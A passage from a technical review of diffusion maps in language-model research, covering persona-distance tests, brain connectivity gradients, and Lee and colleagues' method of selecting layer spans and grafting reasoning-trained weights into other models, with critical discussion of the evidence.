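Grouping could still explain it. *Community Detection on Networks with Ricci Flow* (Ni, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses the same curvature to find communities in networks, because links between communities tend to have negative values. Suppose two groups of ten points each lie in a flat plane, with every pair of points in the same group linked and a single link between the groups. If every link has length 1, the link between the groups has a curvature of −1.6, while links within a group that don't share a point with it have a curvature of 0.89. Matching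 by density doesn't rule this out, because a point that connects two groups can have the same local density as one inside a group.

Xu and colleagues also tested which distance best predicts behaviour. They built 10,000 triplets, each with a reference persona, one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently. They judged similarity by the personas' answers to 150 questions about everyday situations. The table shows how often each distance placed the similar persona closer to the reference, compared with 50% by chance.

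| Distance | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Straight-line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight-line after rescaling directions by their variance | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Diffusion | 65.0% | 64.5% | 63.7% |
| Shortest path | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Shortest path with local rescaling | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Diffusion distance beat cosine similarity by about 3.5 percentage points in each model. This is better evidence that diffusion distance is useful than the separation of role categories, because the test measures what the model does. But rescaling the directions, which involves no random walk or curved surface, came within 0.7 points of diffusion distance, so most of the gain could come from giving more weight to directions with little variance.

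The diffusion map may also have been at a disadvantage, because Xu and colleagues tuned their own method on 200 personas and list no diffusion time among their settings. Running the same behavioural test on Llama 3.1 70B, with several diffusion times and the rescaled straight-line distance as a baseline, would show whether the random walk adds useful information about personas in that model, regardless of whether the surface is curved.

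## Diffusion maps whose points are layers

The maps of months and personas show how a model arranges its inputs. Lee and colleagues instead mapped the parts of a model, with one point for each site in each layer. They looked for the layers that change when a model learns to reason, then copied those layers' weights into other models, which tests whether the map identifies parts that affect behaviour.

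### Ordering brain regions by their connections

The method comes from brain imaging. In *Situating the default-mode network along a principal gradient of macroscale cortical organization*, Margulies, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) used an hour of functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, from each of 820 resting adults. They had a table of how strongly activity was correlated between each pair of 91,282 brain locations, and built a diffusion map in which two locations are close if their rows in this table are similar. Two locations can therefore be close without being strongly correlated with each other, as long as both are strongly correlated with the same other locations.

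Neuroscientists call the resulting eigenvectors gradients. The first ran from areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement to the default-mode network, a set of regions involved in memory, daydreaming and thinking about other people. The second separated the areas for vision from those for hearing, touch and movement.

Vos de Wael, Benkarim and colleagues (2020), in *BrainSpace*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst keeps the largest 10% of the entries in each row, takes the cosine similarity between rows as the affinity, sets the density exponent α to 1/2 and multiplies each eigenvector by λᵗ. PCA gave similar gradients on their data, but with the first two in the opposite order. Diffusion maps were more stable. The correlation between group maps from two days of scanning was above 0.99 for diffusion maps and about 0.72 for PCA.

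The order of the gradients also changes with age. In *Shifting gradients of macroscale cortical organization*, Dong, Margulies and colleagues (2021) studied 190 people aged 6 to 17. In children under 12, the first gradient separated vision from touch and movement. In the older group, it ran from sensory areas to the default-mode network, as it does in adults. *Development of functional connectome gradients during childhood and adolescence* followed 305 children aged 6 to 14 and also describes the adult gradient moving into first place.

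The first two gradients largely exchanged positions between children and adolescents. The first gradient in children had a correlation of 0.80 with the second in adolescents, as did the second in children with the first in adolescents. The persona contrast in Llama 3.1 70B may have changed position in the same way.

Taylor, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Functional hierarchy of the human neocortex across the lifespan*, avoid the problem by aligning each person's gradients with a common template, which lets them follow one contrast through life whatever its position in the list. Among 3,556 people aged from 16 days to 100 years, the contrast between vision and touch was widest at about age 5, and the contrast between sensory areas and the default-mode network was widest at about 19. They caution that the method involves many choices, and that a common template assumes some features of brain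 organisation persist from birth to old age.

### From brain regions to computation sites

The developmental findings led Lee and colleagues to ask whether reasoning training reorganises a language model in a comparable way. They studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three sizes of Ministral, two of Qwen and one of Llama. Each set had a base model, a version tuned to follow instructions and a version trained to reason. The models in a set had the same architecture, so each layer in one had an exact counterpart in the others.

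They recorded activations at 11 sites in every layer, six in the attention block (including its queries, keys and values) and five in the feed-forward block. This gave between 286 and 528 sites per model. The inputs were 87 mathematics problems from the standard MATH-500 collection, a subset the researchers call MATH-87.

CKA supplied the counterpart of the brain's table of correlations. Unlike multi-scale CKA, which uses a walk over inputs, this method builds a walk over sites:

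1. Calculate CKA for every pair of sites, which gives a table with one row per site.
2. Keep the largest 10% of the scores in each row and set the rest to zero.
3. Take the cosine similarity between each pair of rows as the affinity of the two sites.
4. Build the Markov matrix from these affinities and calculate its eigenvectors.

The affinity therefore measures how much two sites' closest partners overlap, rather than the CKA score between them. If all the retained scores were equal, two sites with half their partners in common would have an affinity of 0.5, and two with none in common would have an affinity of 0.

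In the smallest model, each site keeps about 29 partners, the number of sites in two and a half layers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations because they read from the same residual stream, so the walk probably moves mostly between nearby layers. In that case ψ₁ would largely follow depth, as it follows position for points along a line. The first brain gradient is similarly related to physical distance. Margulies and colleagues found that distance along the cortex from the peaks of the default-mode network explained 55% of the gradient's variation.

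Lee and colleagues changed the method used for brain data by normalising the rows without a density correction and by not multiplying the eigenvectors by λᵗ. Diffusion time therefore plays no part in their map, and their results are evidence about eigenvectors, not diffusion distance.

Scaling by λᵗ would have affected the comparison between models, because their eigenvalues can differ. Suppose λ₁ is 0.98 in a base model and 0.97 in its reasoning-trained counterpart. Even if the eigenvectors were identical, the reasoning model's first coordinate would be about 10% smaller than the base model's after ten steps, which would look like a change in the layers. A larger t would also have given ψ₂ and ψ₃ less weight when the researchers aligned the two maps.

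### Where the first coordinate moved

To compare a model with the base model, Lee and colleagues took the first three non-constant eigenvectors of each and applied orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation, with reflections allowed, that brings the model's coordinates as close as possible to the base model's. This corrects for arbitrary signs and for eigenvectors that have swapped order.

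After alignment, the base and reasoning-trained models had broadly similar profiles. But alignment would have removed an exchange like the one between childhood and adolescence, so the similarity doesn't rule one out. Comparing the eigenvectors before alignment would answer the original question more directly.

The researchers averaged the first aligned coordinate over the 11 sites in each layer, then measured how far it had moved:

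displacement of layer ℓ = |g_ℓ(reasoning) − g_ℓ(base)|

where g_ℓ is the layer's average coordinate. They smoothed this profile over three layers and selected the longest run of layers with at least 70% of the maximum displacement. They also set a minimum width of 15% of the layers.

For Llama 8B, this rule selected 15 of the 32 layers, so they raised the threshold to 85% to limit how many weights they would replace. The final spans covered 15% to 35% of the layers in each model, and the average displacement inside them was 1.29 to 2.69 times the average outside.

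A layer can have a large displacement even if its own activations haven't changed, because each coordinate depends on the whole walk. If the earlier line of 12 points represents a network of 12 layers, cutting the probability of stepping between layers 6 and 7 to a quarter of its original value moves the coordinate ψ₁ by 0.33 in those two layers. It also moves ψ₁ by 0.13 in layers 1 and 12, although no link near them has changed.

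Lee and colleagues also shift each map so that its first layer has the same average position as in the base model. In the example, applying this shift without the rotation changes the displacement to 0.46 in layer 6, 0.19 in layer 7 and 0.27 in layer 12, so a change that affected both sides equally now appears unequal.

The rule will select a span even from pure noise, since every smoothed profile has a highest point. One could estimate the noise by building two maps of the same model, each from a different half of the problems, and measuring the displacement between them.

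Across 12 comparisons between models, the median rank correlation between displacement and how much the weights had changed was −0.014, so displacement did not simply measure that change.

### Copying the weights of a span

Lee and colleagues copied all the weights in each selected span from the reasoning-trained model into the instruction-tuned model, without further training. They call this a graft. They tested the grafted model on MATH-87 and on two years of AIME, a harder mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the graft, with layers numbered from 0.

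| Model | Copied layers | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 78.9 → 82.8 | 26.7 → 35.8 | 13.1 → 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 78.2 → 78.9 | 11.9 → 17.5 | 10.0 → 17.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 83.1 → 83.9 | 35.6 → 43.1 | 27.2 → 29.7 |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 41.0 → 47.9 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 0.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 74.3 → 78.2 | 14.2 → 19.4 | 13.3 → 17.2 |
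| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 86.2 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 47.5 | 31.4 → 35.6 |

The mean gains were 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.6), 4.2 points (1.8 to 6.6) and 5.1 points (1.2 to 9.1). Two models lost accuracy on AIME 2024.

Lee and colleagues selected the spans using the models' activations on MATH-87 but not their answers, so the selection could not favour layers that happened to score well. As a further check, they tested the grafts on the other 413 problems in MATH-500. Five of the six models improved, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and Ministral 14B lost 1.0 points.

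A graft usually transferred only a small part of the reasoning model's advantage. On these 413 problems, Llama 8B rose from 50.1% to 53.8%, while the model that supplied the weights scored 86.0%.

Grafts of the same width that didn't overlap the selected span lowered accuracy on average. With these grafts, models still solved 82.2% of the problems they could already solve, compared with 91.9% for grafts of the selected spans. They also solved 10.0% of the previously unsolved problems, compared with 18.1%.

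Reasoning models write longer solutions, and so did the models with grafts in the selected spans. To test whether length alone explained the gains, the researchers made five of the original models continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever they stopped too early. This didn't consistently match the grafts' gains, although on MATH-87 the shorter of two target lengths did slightly better than the graft in Ministral 8B and 14B.

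The approach also worked in one medical model, a version of Llama 8B with extra medical training. Copying the model's layers 13 to 18 into its instruction-tuned parent raised the parent's accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Copying the parent's layers into the medical model didn't lower the medical model's accuracy. The span can therefore carry medical ability to another model, but the medical model doesn't depend on that span alone. Lee and colleagues did not try copying other layers from the medical model, so this experiment doesn't show that the span chosen using the map works better than a random one.

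### Does the diffusion map choose better spans?

The graft results show that the selected spans are useful, but a simpler method might have found equally good ones. Lee and colleagues compared three alternatives of the same width. The first used the layers whose weights changed most. The second used the layers whose rows in the full CKA table changed most by straight-line distance. The third used the middle of the network, which in Ministral 14B was also the span selected with the map.

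| Alternative | Mean advantage of the diffusion map's span | Comparisons in which it was better |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in weights | 7.1 points | 18 of 18 |
| Largest change in CKA | 4.9 points | 18 of 18 |
| Middle of the network | 6.8 points | 13 of 15, with one tie |

The comparison with CKA is the best evidence that the diffusion map helps, because both methods start from the same table of scores. But the 18 comparisons come from only six choices of span, one per model, each tested on three sets of problems. If the two methods were equally good, the diffusion map would win for all six models by chance about one time in 64.

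The alternatives may also have done worse because they chose spans at the ends of the network, where grafts tend to do damage. The method based on weights chose a span starting at layer 0 or 1 in four models, and the CKA method chose a span that included the last layer in two. The map's selection rule excludes the last layer. But the map's spans also outperformed the middle of the network by a similar margin, so avoiding the ends can't be the whole explanation.

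It is also unclear which step gives the method its advantage over plain CKA. Between the CKA table and the final span, Lee and colleagues discard 90% of the scores, compare rows by cosine similarity, calculate eigenvectors and align them. Applying PCA to the same reduced table, with the same alignment, would show whether the random walk matters. Vos de Wael and colleagues obtained similar brain gradients from PCA, which suggests that it might not matter much.

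### How much the result depends on the inputs

A map describes how a model behaves on particular inputs, and spans selected using inputs other than MATH-87 were less useful. When Lee and colleagues selected spans using AIME problems, only two of the six AIME 2024 spans overlapped the MATH-87 span, and none of the AIME 2025 spans did. They compared each graft with the average of three random grafts of the same width outside its span. The selected graft beat this average in five of six models when both selection and testing used MATH-87, but in only three for AIME 2024 and one for AIME 2025.

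They suggest that the map is more informative when the model can handle the inputs. But the AIME sets have 30 problems instead of 87, so their maps may just be noisier. Building maps from 30 easy problems would help separate these explanations.

Spans selected using Wikipedia text also usually did worse than the MATH-87 spans, but they did better in three of 18 comparisons. For example, Ministral 14B scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 with the Wikipedia span and 47.5% with the MATH-87 span.

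The selected span also depends on the reference model and the threshold. Using the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model as the reference completely changed the selected spans in all three Ministral sets. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% moved Qwen 7B's span from layers 12–18 to layers 4–7, but Qwen 14B's span stayed the same at every threshold from 60% to 90%.

The confidence intervals are wide because they come from only three runs. The selected span scored higher than the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, but the interval for the difference excluded zero in only eight. All three runs used the same problems, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty from having so few problems. On a 30-problem AIME test, the mean gain of 5.1 points equals about one and a half problems.

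Ministral 14B shows how much the results can vary. In the main experiment, its graft lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 0.6 points. In the experiment on solution length, which placed the instructions differently in the prompt, the same graft raised accuracy from 45.0% to 51.9%.

### A span followed through training

Lee and colleagues also followed layers 8 to 14 of OLMo 3 7B, whose checkpoints are public, through its first stage of reasoning training. Their maturity index measures how far the displacement pattern in these layers has progressed from the base model (0) towards the end of the stage (1). It reached 0.09 after 1,000 training steps, 0.41 after 2,000 and 0.97 after 12,000.

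Over the seven intermediate checkpoints, the maturity index correlated with accuracy on the three tests at 0.91 to 0.97. But two quantities that both rise during training will usually be correlated. On AIME 2025, another span of the same width reached a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for layers 8 to 14. Accuracy on the two AIME tests also rose by 13 to 18 points after 12,000 steps, when the index had almost stopped changing.

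They then copied seven-layer spans from each checkpoint into the base model, at 13 positions. The base model solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems. With layers 8 to 14 from the checkpoint at 20,000 steps, it solved 47.3, the best result for any position or checkpoint. With the same layers from the checkpoint at the end of the stage, it solved 41.7, the fourth-best result among the 13 positions. The best position for that checkpoint was layers 22 to 28, with 44.7.
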